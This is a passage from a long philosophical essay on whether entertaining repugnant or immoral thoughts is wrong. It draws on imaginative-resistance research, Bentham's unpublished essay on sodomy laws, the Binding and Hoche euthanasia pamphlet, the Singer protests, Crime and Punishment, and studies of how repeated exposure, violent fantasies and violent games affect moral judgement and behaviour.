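Wormley and colleagues conclude that American Protestants consider immoral thoughts as bad as actions. That reading is generous, because the group's score of 3.16 is barely above the middle of the scale. Protestants in Brazil clearly held this view, while American Jews and nonreligious Americans clearly did not.

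Among American Jews and Protestants, answers to this question accounted for nearly all of the difference in how they judged Mr. B. The obvious interpretation is that people learn from their tradition how much thoughts matter and judge him accordingly. But everyone answered the question after reading about Mr. B, so some may have adjusted the principle to fit their verdict. Or Protestants may be harsher only because they expect thoughts to turn into deeds. *Religion, Likelihood of Action, and the Morality of Mentality* (2003), a later study, found that they do expect this more than Jews do, but that the expectation does not explain away the difference over whether thoughts have moral status.

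The comparisons between countries are less reliable. Answers to the questions about Mr. B did not correlate with one another in the same way in every group. Most of the national differences in how people judged him disappeared once the researchers controlled for sex, education and religiosity, though differences over the general principle remained. Participants had also just read about adultery, and might have answered differently after a story about a poisoned dog.

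This is a reason to be cautious about arguments that rely on people's reactions to a case, such as the one about the two survivors, because those reactions may depend on who is asked. It doesn't show which tradition is right, but it does show how readily people pass judgement without the facts that Aquinas considered decisive. The story doesn't say whether Mr. B enjoys imagining the affair, feels tempted by it, or is working out how to keep away from his colleague.

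### Mixed purposes

If somebody did ask Mr. B why he thinks about the affair, he might not know. Most people have several reasons for what they think about, and can be wrong about all of them.

The crime novelist wants to entertain her readers and pay her rent. She may also have given the victim her former husband's laugh and enjoyed the poisoning more as a result. An advocate of the intermediate view can consistently call her pride in the plot innocent and condemn her pleasure in revenge, but that doesn't settle whether she should write the chapter. Very few crime novels would exist if their writers needed pure motives. Presumably she should write it, since she has a good reason to imagine the murder and can deal with her feelings about her former husband some other way.

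Self-deception is harder to deal with. McCormick draws on the philosopher Jerome Neu, who follows Freud in thinking that dreams and daydreams express wishes indirectly and in distorted form. Whether or not Freud's theory is right, a person who dreams about sleeping with a sibling doesn't necessarily want to. Imagining the genie's offer is little help, because nobody has ever had such an offer and people can only guess how they would respond. A reader who commented on the OUPblog essay raised a similar difficulty. Some fantasies might relieve a desire instead of strengthening it, so a person who wants to avoid the bad ones has to know which effect a fantasy is having.

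An anxious person tends to assume the worst about the purpose of his own thoughts, while a complacent person tends to attribute all of his to curiosity. Two people applying this view may therefore judge themselves differently even if they are thinking the same thing for the same reason. Outsiders have even less evidence of a thinker's purpose, and a thought monitor would have to identify a purpose that the thinker himself may have got wrong.

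Inquiry can also serve as an excuse. The man with the grudge might enrol in a seminar on the ethics of revenge and spend it thinking about his colleague. He would then have a respectable purpose but still enjoy the same thoughts. Some signs might distinguish him from the philosopher. He would be bored if the seminar moved on to somebody else's enemy, whereas she could consider a different tyrant without losing interest. He would also rather not hear the best objection to poisoning, which she wants to hear. Finally, she can finish her inquiry when she answers her question or reaches a deadline.

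These signs are fallible. A woman who survived a massacre may study one killer for the rest of her life, with no interest in studying another instead, and still be a serious historian. The accusation is also as easy to abuse as the excuse, since anyone who dislikes an argument can accuse the person making it of enjoying the thought. Aquinas's distinction works best when people apply it to their own thoughts, with some modesty about the answer, and is a poor basis for judging strangers.

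### Imagining that the murder was right

Suppose the moral philosopher has excellent motives and no cruel pleasures. The intermediate view allows her both tasks of moral exploration, imagining a wrong act and imagining that the act is right, but permission might not be enough for the second task.

Audiences follow Macbeth through the murder of Duncan without difficulty, and many viewers of *Breaking Bad* side with Walter White, a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord and a killer. Richard Moran, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the name "imaginative resistance", asked what would happen if the play treated the same murder as unfortunate only because it interfered with Macbeth's sleep. Most people would find that version much harder to accept. In Kendall Walton's one-sentence example, Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. Readers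 resist this claim, as they do the claim that Craig was right to shoot the couple in the fast lane, and attribute it to the narrator. Gendler calls this effect a "doubling of the narrator".

Hume gave two reasons for resisting poems that leave vicious behaviour uncondemned: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." Philosophers have since disagreed about whether people resist such sentiments because they cannot enter into them or because it would be improper to do so.

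Walton suspects that readers cannot do it. Like Weatherson, he traces the difficulty to the way moral facts depend on other facts. Once the story has established that Giselda killed her daughter for being a girl, a reader may have no idea what it would mean for that to be right. He points out that something similar happens with jokes. If an author tells a feeble knock-knock joke and adds that it was hilarious, readers still think it was feeble.

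Gendler, who thinks that readers are unwilling, thought Walton's side assumed that people cannot imagine impossible things, which Walton denies. To show that they can, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. Readers manage by attending to one part of the story at a time. She reasoned that if they can imagine that, something other than impossibility must be stopping them with Giselda. Her own explanation is that readers are declining to take the outlook of Giselda's story into the actual world. This explanation relies on the fact that people learn from realistic fiction. Someone who reads a novel about doctors in San Francisco may learn about thyroid disease, and could pick up a view about baby girls in the same way.

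Gendler's account has trouble explaining the feeble joke. Few readers can be afraid that a bad joke will corrupt their sense of humour, yet they still don't find it funny. Her account fits the moral cases better, because something is at stake in them. Both explanations may be partly right, as Emine Hande Tuna argues. On Tuna's account, readers cannot imagine the claim while keeping the whole story consistent, as they would with a belief. They could imagine it piecemeal, but they are unwilling to.

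Gregory Currie's explanation implies that even a philosopher with good motives would reveal the kind of desire that Aquinas condemned if she succeeded in imagining that Giselda did right. Currie holds that to imagine this, a reader has to imagine wanting baby girls to die, which she can do only if she already has some such desire. This seems too strong. A historian who has read enough letters and laws from a society that killed unwanted daughters may come to see how the killing looked right to the parents, and it would be odd to infer that she wants any child dead.

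Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, tested Todd's suspicion that the puzzle comes from philosophers' sparse stories, with mixed results. Ordinary readers felt the resistance too. But OnFiction (2014), a blog about the psychology of fiction, reports that people who knew Greek myths well had less trouble imagining the morality in a story of that kind. In the second study, changing the genre altered how much people resisted the same claim. The psychologists Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes have since developed a questionnaire, described in *Measuring the unimaginable*, to measure how strongly a person tends to resist. Scores predicted how easily people could imagine difficult scenarios, even after the researchers allowed for gender and politics.

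*The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, by Kim, Kneer and Stuart, is the most direct test of whether moral and other value claims are harder to imagine than strange facts. The researchers analysed answers from 845 people, each of whom read one short scenario. Some scenarios contained an odd factual claim, and others contained an odd claim about morality, humour or beauty. In one, Picasso's greatest student leaves behind a single canvas, painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, and in the most extreme version it is "without doubt one of the most beautiful works ever made". Participants said whether the claim was true in the story and how difficult it was to imagine. They also rated how unusual and surprising it was and how different a world would be if it were true, and the researchers combined these ratings into a "weirdness" score.

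People were noticeably less willing to accept the value claims than the factual claims as true in the story, but they did not find the value claims much harder to imagine. Weirdness explained 27% of the variation in how hard claims were to imagine, and whether a claim concerned values or facts explained only another 1.9 percentage points. Weirdness explained just 6.1% of the variation in whether people accepted claims as true in the story, and the type of claim explained a further 13.2 points.

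This counts against the simple idea that people can imagine any fact but no morality foreign to their own, though it is less damaging to the particular cases philosophers worry about. Only one of the three kinds of value claim was moral, and the main analysis combined it with the claims about jokes and paintings. A repugnant moral claim may also seem weird because it is repugnant, and if so, controlling for weirdness removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Participants who said they could easily imagine the yellow canvas as a masterpiece may also have only supposed that it was one. Moran distinguishes working out what would follow if a claim were true from trying on the outlook of someone who believes it, and a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't show which a participant did.

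The second task of moral exploration is therefore probably harder than the first, at least when it means trying on an outlook and not just supposing that it is correct. This holds even for a reader who is alone, with nobody to disapprove. Adam Green (2024) suggests that her community still influences her. When people meet a position that their community considers indefensible, he argues, they tend to stop deliberating and reaffirm the boundary, even if the position appears in a story. This resembles the moral cleansing in Tetlock's theory, although Green proposes it as an explanation and does not measure it.

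She also can't judge how wrong the outlook is by how strongly she resists it. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez (2018) argues that audiences who side with a murderous man such as Walter White find it much harder to side with an equally ruthless woman. If Clavel-Vazquez is right, they resist the woman partly because she breaks the rules for women.

Readers don't always resist a story's unfamiliar morality. In Jean Craighead George's novel *My Side of the Mountain* (1959), a fourteen-year-old boy runs away from New York and lives alone in a hollow tree. His father comes to look for him only after several months, is impressed, and goes home the next day. Bradford Skow reports that he saw nothing wrong with this when he first read the book. He argues that readers resist a story's moral judgement only when the question of whether it is correct stands out. A novelist can therefore lead readers into an unfamiliar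 morality by never stating it, while a philosopher who announces that infanticide is right has chosen the hardest approach. But readers who drift into an outlook in this way haven't examined it. To do that they have to ask whether the father behaved well, and most will then probably decide that he did not.

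## Has moral progress depended on repugnant thoughts?

People who defend moral exploration often argue from history that some opinions that once disgusted nearly everyone turned out to be right, and that somebody had to think them first. This could mean that repugnant thoughts have sometimes helped people find out what was right, which one good example would establish. It could mean that moral progress would not have happened without such thoughts, which is much harder to show. Or it could mean that people do more good than harm overall when they think whatever they like, which we can test only if we also count the heretics who were wrong.

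### Bentham's unpublished essay

Eighteenth-century English law punished sex between men by hanging. About 1785, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote more than sixty manuscript pages asking what justified the punishment. In *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham 1978), he says he has been "tormenting" himself "for years" to find a sufficient reason for such severity and can find none.

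Bentham held that the law should punish an act only if it does harm, so he looked for the harm in sex between men. Both men feel pleasure, and if one is unwilling, the act is a different crime, a kind of rape. Their neighbours have nothing to fear, because nobody has to join in. Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakens men, but Bentham pointed out that the Greeks and Romans practised it widely and had a better reputation as soldiers than any modern nation. Voltaire had written that it would destroy mankind if it became general. Bentham answered that this is truer of celibacy, so a country that burns men to protect its population ought to roast its monks over a slow fire. He took the worry that women would lose husbands more seriously, but he thought few would, since men also marry for children, family alliances and lasting company.

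Bentham found disgust harder to answer. As a utilitarian he had to count every pain, and he did count the pain of people sickened by the thought of what their neighbours do. But he observed that the act disgusts only the person who thinks of it, since the man who does it enjoys it. Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, singles out two of his reasons for not punishing anyone on this ground: the disgust rests on prejudice, so it would shrink if people heard the arguments, and these men already suffered more than enough from other people's hatred. Bentham also warned that if dislike were a sufficient reason to punish, nobody would know where to stop, and that a Protestant who burned men for this could hardly blame the Spaniards for burning Moors.

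People could not hear Bentham's arguments because he did not dare publish them. In 1779, while preparing a penal code for a prize competition in Berne, he wrote to ask whether competitors should state their opinions on "crimes of impurity" in full. He had written his own for his private satisfaction but wasn't sure he should show them to anyone. In his notes he complained that a writer who does not approach the subject in a rage has already condemned himself. People in the hospital experiment judged Robert in much the same way when he did not reject the money at once.

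England hanged fifty men for sodomy between 1805 and 1832. Others stood in the pillory, where a crowd might break a man's bones or knock out an eye, according to *The Improlific Appetite*, a New Republic review of a history by Louis Crompton, who edited Bentham's essay. The review adds that keeping an open mind was as dangerous as being personally involved, because it invited gossip. Bentham uses words like "abomination" and "miserable taste" throughout the essay, and the danger makes it hard to know whether he meant them. He may have followed the argument despite his own disgust, or he may have been protecting himself even in a private manuscript.

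Bentham returned to the subject in old age and wrote another two hundred pages in 1814 and 1816. Schofield (2014), in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?*, reports that Bentham expected publication to ruin his reputation. He hoped these later essays might appear after his death, but his editor left them out of the collected works. *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill*, in The Conversation, recounts that a cataloguer in the 1930s wrote "Would be prosecuted if published today" on the folder.

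England carried out its last hangings for sodomy in 1835 and decriminalised sex between consenting men in private in 1967. Bentham's 1785 essay wasn't published until 1978, so it cannot have contributed, and the reformers reached a similar conclusion without it. The essay therefore shows that a repugnant thought can be right, but it is a poor example of one that did any good. Many of the politicians who voted for reform, unlike Bentham, still considered sex between men immoral, and only had to accept that it should be legal.

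The freedom of mind that people admire in Bentham's essay of 1785 also led him to conclusions they may find repugnant. He felt sorry for unmarried mothers, whom society drove into prostitution and an early death, and argued that it would be far better to destroy the child than the woman. In a manuscript of 1804, he defended torturing a criminal if nothing else would save a hundred innocent people from torture.

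### A joke about animals

Bentham did publish one unfashionable idea. In a footnote to a book of 1789, he argued that the law should forbid cruelty to animals. Three years later the same idea appeared as a joke. Mary Wollstonecraft had just argued for the rights of women, and Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato, answered her in an anonymous pamphlet, *A vindication of the rights of brutes*. He argued that her reasoning would work just as well for dogs, cats and horses. Since everyone took it for granted that animals had no rights, this was meant to show that her reasoning was wrong. The theosophical website Philaletheians describes chapters on why humans should give up meat and learn the language of brutes, and a last one that presents magpies as natural musicians, oxen as arithmeticians and dogs as actors.

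Taylor risked little with the joke, because he could expect his readers to laugh with him. Thirty years later Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to cattle and horses. The reformer Henry Salt, in a passage reprinted in the *Victorian Anthology*, called the pamphlet a notable case of one generation's mockery becoming the next one's reality. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer opened *Animal Liberation* (1975) with the pamphlet. He agreed with Taylor that the argument extends from women to animals, but didn't find the result absurd. Equality, as he understood it, meant giving the same weight to similar interests, so a dog's interest in not being kicked matters even though the dog has no interest in voting.

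Taylor probably had little to do with the change in the law, and Bentham had already made the case in earnest. The pamphlet is interesting because Taylor worked out the implications of a view that he presented as ridiculous. He may have been half serious, since he later translated an ancient treatise against eating animals. Either way, later readers could use his reasoning without finding the view ridiculous.

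### The surgeon with five dying patients

Philosophers construct arguments like Taylor's on purpose. In a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a surgeon has five patients who will die without organ transplants. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could save all five by killing him and transplanting his organs.

The example works better because it is horrible. Suppose someone believes that people should always do whatever saves the most lives. That sounds humane, but it implies that the surgeon should kill the young man, so if he shouldn't, the principle is false. With a milder example, a reader could accept the consequence and keep the principle.

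Philosophers often add that the operations are certain to succeed, that no other organs are available and that nobody will ever find out. These additions make the story less believable, but each removes a reason for sparing the young man that is unrelated to the principle. A reader who is still horrified can't be worrying about lawsuits or about patients avoiding hospitals. Anscombe complained that such examples unrealistically allow only two courses of action. Her complaint would be fair if the story were advice to a surgeon, but it is a test of a principle and, like a laboratory experiment, has to be artificial.

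The test can show that a principle conflicts with a moral reaction, but each reader has to decide which of the two they are surer of. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagined a society that draws lots to decide which healthy people must die so that their organs can save several others. He argued that the patients who need organs are innocent too, and could fairly say that a society without the lottery lets them die to protect people who were luckier. Most readers are horrified and conclude that something in Harris's reasoning must be wrong. Harris thought the horror was at least as doubtful as the reasoning, which is how Singer treated Taylor's laughter.

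### Paying for a kidney

Most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and patients die waiting for transplants. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, asked 3,417 Americans whether they would support a system of payments for organs. About 52% said they would, compared with 72% of those who had first read how payments could relieve the shortage.

The text worked because it was about organs. In *Markets and Morals*, an experiment from the same year, the same researchers gave people general information about the benefits of markets, and it made no difference. Extra time doesn't seem to help much either. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs and moral repugnance*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) had 1,500 people judge transactions such as kidney sales. Half had to answer within 10 seconds for a short statement or 35 seconds for a longer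 scenario, and the other half had to wait that long before answering. The researchers expected the hurried group to be more averse to the transactions but found no difference, though half a minute is not long to reconsider a moral conviction.

The people who came to support organ payments may not have learned anything about right and wrong. They had read only one side of the case, and a text about poor people who sold a kidney and regretted it might have brought support back down. The experiment shows that many people will give up a repugnance for a reason they find persuasive, which may still be a bad reason.

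### Binding and Hoche

In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, both eminent German professors, published *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*. Binding first proposed permitting the killing of dying patients who ask for death, then extended the permission to people with severe intellectual disabilities, who in his opinion had neither the will to live nor the will to die. A lawyer and two doctors would approve each case. Hoche called such people ballast and calculated what their care cost the nation, the same comparison that so offends people when Robert makes it about Johnny.

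Neither man risked nearly as much as Bentham had. Some colleagues objected, but the proposal was a respectable subject for discussion. One opponent, Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum in Saxony, asked the parents of children there whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. He expected them to refuse, but 119 of the 162 who answered said yes.

The Nazi government began killing disabled people in 1939. By August 1941 it had gassed about 70,000 of them, and it later killed many more by starvation and drugs. It acted in secret and without anyone's consent, neither of which Binding had proposed. Historians disagree about how much the programme owed to the pamphlet, since the regime had its own eugenic ideas and wanted hospital beds for the war. But Binding and Hoche had supplied a vocabulary and made killing patients something doctors could debate. In 1939 Hitler's physician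 Theo Morell cited even Meltzer's survey as evidence that parents would go along.

A defender of moral exploration could point out that Binding and Hoche believed and recommended their idea, which is much more than entertaining it. But advocates succeed by getting other people to entertain an idea, and some of those people go on to accept it.

Opponents of the killings also used imagined cases. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings. He told his congregation that if the state may kill people because they are unproductive, then it may kill the old, the incurably ill and soldiers who come home crippled. Like Thomson's surgeon case, the example of the returning soldier shows what a principle permits by applying it to someone whose death the audience could not accept. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, though historians dispute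 how far the sermon influenced him.

### Repugnance as a warning

Germans who recoiled from Hoche's arithmetic were right, whether or not they could answer him. Leon Kass defended this kind of reaction in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), shortly after Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. He thought nobody could fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or with mutilating a corpse, but that this did not make the revulsion suspect. He argued that in some important cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't put into words.

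Kass admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. He also gave ordinary reasons against cloning, for instance that parents would come to treat a child as a product. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum have replied that people felt the same deep disgust at Jews and homosexuals, and trusted it just as much.

When someone looks for the harm in an act that disgusts people and finds none, Bentham would conclude that the disgust is a prejudice, while Kass would say that the search may have missed something. Hoche did miss a harm when he maintained that the patients were "mentally dead" and so lost nothing by dying. A reader who trusted horror over Hoche's psychiatry would have been safer, but a reader who always trusted horror over argument would also have kept the death penalty for sex between men in Bentham's time.

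One difference between the cases is that Bentham's argument relied on what the men themselves wanted, while Hoche relied on his own opinion of what other people could feel. Repugnance is probably most useful as a reason to recheck claims like Hoche's, though we can't infer from it what the check will find.

### The protests against Peter Singer

Singer holds that a newborn is not yet a person with a right to life, and that parents of a severely disabled newborn should be able to decide, with their doctors, to end its life. In 1989 two German hosts invited him to speak: Lebenshilfe, an organisation for people with intellectual disabilities and their parents, and the University of Dortmund. Disability groups protested, and neither talk took place. In Saarbrücken protesters drowned him out with whistles until his host asked them to explain themselves, and a discussion followed. In 1991, when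 he went to Zurich to talk about animals, a man tore off Singer's glasses and smashed them.

Singer's views reminded the protesters of Binding and Hoche, in a country where some of the doctors who took part in the killings had gone on practising. They also held that their right to life was not a topic for debate. They said that a university that invites someone to argue about it has already accepted that reasonable people might decide against them. Singer was asking people in wheelchairs to listen to him argue that their parents could rightly have had them killed.

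Singer's parents were Jewish refugees from Vienna, and he lost three grandparents in the Holocaust. He answered that the Nazis had killed people for the sake of the state, whereas he wanted to leave the decision to parents. He added that German doctors were already letting some disabled newborns die, and that nobody could examine this practice without being able to discuss it. The protests also failed to suppress his views. By his account, the German edition of *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in the year after the protests began than in all its previous years.

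The protesters were right that moral exploration can be much harder on the people discussed than on the person doing it. That is a good reason to take care over who takes part in a discussion, but a weaker reason not to have one. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disabled American lawyer, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002, although she feared that she was lending him respectability. She argued that having a disability does not predict a worse life, which challenged a factual assumption behind his case. She could speak about this from experience, but Hoche's patients had no chance to do so.

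### Raskolnikov's arithmetic

A scene in Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *Crime and Punishment* (1866) resembles the surgeon case. In a St Petersburg tavern, a student tells an officer that someone ought to kill a spiteful old pawnbroker and use her money to save a hundred families from ruin. He says that one death for a hundred lives is simple arithmetic. The officer asks whether he would do it himself. The student says of course not, because he was only arguing about what would be just. Raskolnikov, a former student sitting at the next table, has been thinking the same thing and has not ruled out doing it.

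In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker with an axe. When her half-sister Lizaveta comes home, he kills her too, though she is gentle and poor, just the kind of person the money was supposed to help. A philosopher using the murder as a thought experiment would have stipulated that nobody comes home. Raskolnikov hides the purse under a stone without looking inside, and his judges later find it hard to believe that he never knew it held 317 roubles. He finally tells Sonya, a young woman who has become a prostitute to feed her family, that he killed to find out whether he was one of the extraordinary people who may step over a moral law, not to help his mother or benefit mankind.

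Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, gives his last money to a dead man's widow, and readers who spend days inside his head often catch themselves hoping he will escape. They can learn from him how a generous man uses a respectable argument to hide a different motive from himself, and that they might do the same. A murderer they couldn't understand would have taught them only that some people are dangerous. Readers feel little imaginative resistance to the novel because Dostoevsky never asks them to agree that the murder was right.

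*Crime and Punishment* can't show that the student's arithmetic is wrong. Dostoevsky disliked the radical ideas of the 1860s and arranged the plot against them. In another novel, Lizaveta might have stayed out, and a calmer killer might have saved the hundred families. A novelist can help readers understand how someone goes wrong in a particular way, but finding out how often people do so requires data.

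### Whether fiction makes people understand others better

*Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) reported that people who read a few pages of literary fiction were then better at working out what others think and feel than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. In the main test, participants looked at photographs of pairs of eyes and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind.

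The result has not held up well. Panero and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 792 participants and found no benefit from reading a single passage. Camerer and colleagues (2018) also failed to reproduce it in a project that repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Panero and colleagues found that people who had read more fiction over their lives scored higher, but perhaps people who are good at reading faces enjoy novels more.

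Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 experimental studies and estimated that reading fiction has a small benefit, about 0.15 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had just read fiction would have about a 54% chance of outscoring one who had not.

Even a large effect would be little evidence that readers learn morality from wicked characters such as Raskolnikov. Someone can name the emotion in a pair of eyes without understanding why that person would commit murder, and a skilled swindler may do very well on the test. None of these experiments measured whether readers got better at judging right and wrong, so the case for such learning still rests mainly on what readers and critics find in particular books.

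### Wrongs that nobody sees

People eventually noticed the mistakes discussed so far, but Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that there are probably others that remain unnoticed. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many members of a society.

He gives two arguments. Nearly every past society committed such wrongs, and many of those involved believed they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

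The other argument is about probability. Suppose someone considers 15 practices, including abortion, imprisonment and the treatment of the world's poor, and is 95% sure that each one is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophically wrong.

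The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. Williams notes that some of them exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of having avoided them all would fall to 25%. But mistakes can also occur together, because a society that is wrong about pigs is probably wrong about chickens. If a society that made one of the 15 always made the rest, the chance would be 95%. Williams replies that a full list would be much longer than 15 and that some mistakes deserve a probability above 5%, which seems reason enough to keep worrying.

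There is often no safe side to take on a moral question, because we could be wrong in either direction. Williams asks readers to consider that abortion may be as serious as murder, and also that a culture may be wrecking millions of lives by teaching women to raise children they conceived by accident. Many people find one or the other offensive even to raise. A society that forbids either thought assumes it has already answered the question correctly.

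Williams's remedy is faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns. Much of this requires no repugnant thoughts. To stop killing dolphins, for example, people might need to discover that dolphins are self-aware and to invent a better fishing net. Williams would even consider giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more social and psychological data. That would do more harm than good if it led people to explore fewer moral ideas.

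### The heretics people remember

Reformers have often worked by arousing repugnance. British campaigners against the slave trade printed a diagram of the ship *Brookes* showing captives packed into its hold, and it horrified people who had never thought about how sugar reached their tables. In 1842 a government report included drawings of children dragging coal carts through tunnels, and within months Parliament banned women and boys under ten from working underground. People could be appalled by these pictures without entertaining a forbidden opinion, so moral progress does not always depend on repugnant thoughts. But progress is hard without them when the repugnance is mistaken, as it was with Bentham's subject, because somebody has to ask whether the disgusting thing does any harm.

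It is much harder to say whether free exploration does more good than harm. People remember Bentham because later generations came to agree with him, and they remember Binding and Hoche because of what followed. Most repugnant proposals probably had no effect and have been forgotten. A fair test would take every shocking moral pamphlet from, say, 1785 and 1920, count how many were right, and trace what each one led to. Nobody seems to have done this. Anyone who tried would also have to judge the pamphlets by present-day morality, which, if Williams is right, contains serious mistakes of its own.

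The answer also depends on what would replace free exploration. A rule that stopped Hoche and spared Bentham would be worth having, but their societies did the opposite. England frightened Bentham into silence for the rest of his life, while a Leipzig publisher printed Binding and Hoche's pamphlet and brought out a second edition two years later. Anyone who hopes to prevent another such pamphlet by policing repugnant thoughts needs a test that would have identified this one in 1920.

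## Does dwelling on wrongdoing change the one who does it?

German doctors who heard Binding and Hoche's proposal repeatedly may have minded it a little less each time. Many people who distrust moral exploration fear this more than any particular bad argument. They think someone who spends long enough with a repugnant idea will get used to it and may end up acting on it. There is better evidence that people get used to such ideas than that doing so leads them to act.

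### Wrongdoing that becomes familiar

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants read short descriptions of misconduct, such as corporate wrongdoing or sharing fake news, and later rated them along with descriptions they hadn't seen. They judged the familiar misdeeds less unethical and less deserving of punishment than the new ones.

Only minutes separated the readings in those experiments, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) reports a longer test, in which 607 Americans received five headlines a day by text for 15 days. The headlines described corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, each participant rated 16 false headlines, eight they had received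 and eight new ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100. The new headlines averaged 80.85 and the familiar ones 79.40.

The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes two further experiments, in which each repetition seemed to come from a different source. People might have taken this as a sign that the misconduct was notorious and judged it more harshly, but they were again more lenient:

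| How people met the misconduct | Participants | Drop in rating (points out of 100) | Effect size (*d*z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical headlines, minutes apart | 1,261 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Text messages over 15 days | 607 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Headlines from different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Posts by different social media users | 807 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

These effects are small. In the text-message study, an effect size of 0.12 means that roughly 55% of people would judge the familiar misdeeds more leniently and 45% more harshly. Each further repetition also mattered less. A headline's rating fell by about half a point each time the number of viewings doubled, so a misdeed people had seen 16 times scored only about two points below one they had seen once.

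People were also less angry about the familiar misdeeds, and this drop in anger statistically accounted for about two thirds of the change. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. Repetition therefore seems to weaken the feeling more than the conviction behind it, and a philosopher who judges a case by reasoning through it may have some protection from the effect.

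This weakening is not obviously a corruption. A magistrate hearing her thousandth burglary case is probably less angry than she was at her first, and may sentence more fairly as a result. But anger also moves people to protest, and a public that has stopped being angry about a scandal may let it continue. The researchers did not measure whether participants protested less or behaved worse themselves. They also did not ask anyone to imagine committing the misdeeds or to argue for them, so the experiments are better evidence about reading the news than about moral exploration.

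Making excuses for one's own conduct may be more dangerous than dwelling on wrongdoing. According to *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, people who justified something unethical they had done were more likely to do it again, and to go further. This happened mainly among people who cared less about being moral. But these people had already done something wrong and had a reason to excuse it, which isn't true of a student who examines an argument for theft.

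### Murderous daydreams

Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets (1993) asked American students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone. In their first study 73% of the men and 66% of the women said yes, and in their second 79% and 58%. Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed as 'bullshit'* reports that the psychologist David Buss later put the figures at 91% of men and 84% of women. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation* cites a study of less extreme fantasies, in which 36% of young people in Switzerland had imagined taking violent revenge.

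Almost none of these people will ever kill anyone. Even in 1993, a violent year in the United States, fewer than one American in ten thousand was murdered. A fantasy of killing is therefore almost useless for predicting that a particular person will kill. This doesn't prove that such fantasies are harmless, since smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

Researchers have to follow people over time to see whether violent fantasies make them violent. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,555 people who had started school in Zurich in 2004. At 17, 20 and 24, participants said how often in the past month they had thought about killing, hurting or humiliating someone. Such thoughts became less common between 17 and 20, and continued to decline among men until 24. If each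 violent thought reliably led to more, their average frequency should have risen.

People who had more violent thoughts than their peers at 17 tended to have more at 20 as well. Boys who were more aggressive between 7 and 11 had noticeably more violent thoughts as young men (a standardised coefficient of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship). The link was weaker among girls (0.27). Mistreatment may be another cause. Eisner's team had earlier found that bullied teenagers have more violent fantasies, but he told Neuroscience News in *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize* that his team had not examined whether the fantasies lead to violence.

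Eisner and colleagues also cite studies in which people who repeatedly mentally rehearsed aggressive scenes were more likely to be violent. This held for psychiatric patients, convicted offenders and ordinary people. The rehearsal may have contributed to the violence, or the same anger may have produced both.

An experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman (2002) helps separate these explanations. He had 600 students each write an essay, which a supposed fellow student then insulted. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly for two minutes. All of them could then blast their critic with loud noise through headphones. The students who had thought about their critic were the angriest and chose the harshest blasts, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

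Since Bushman assigned the students at random, differences in temperament can't easily explain the result. The study is the best evidence here that dwelling on a grievance can affect what someone does, at least for a few minutes. It also counts against the popular idea that violent fantasies relieve anger. But these students were thinking about a real person who had just insulted them, which makes them similar to the man who imagines tormenting a colleague and very different from a crime novelist planning a murder scene.

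### Violent games

Violent video games are a useful test because players rehearse killing for hundreds of hours, usually without hating anyone. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played more violent games became slightly more physically aggressive than their earlier behaviour predicted. The standardised effect was about 0.08 after the researchers allowed for other differences between players.

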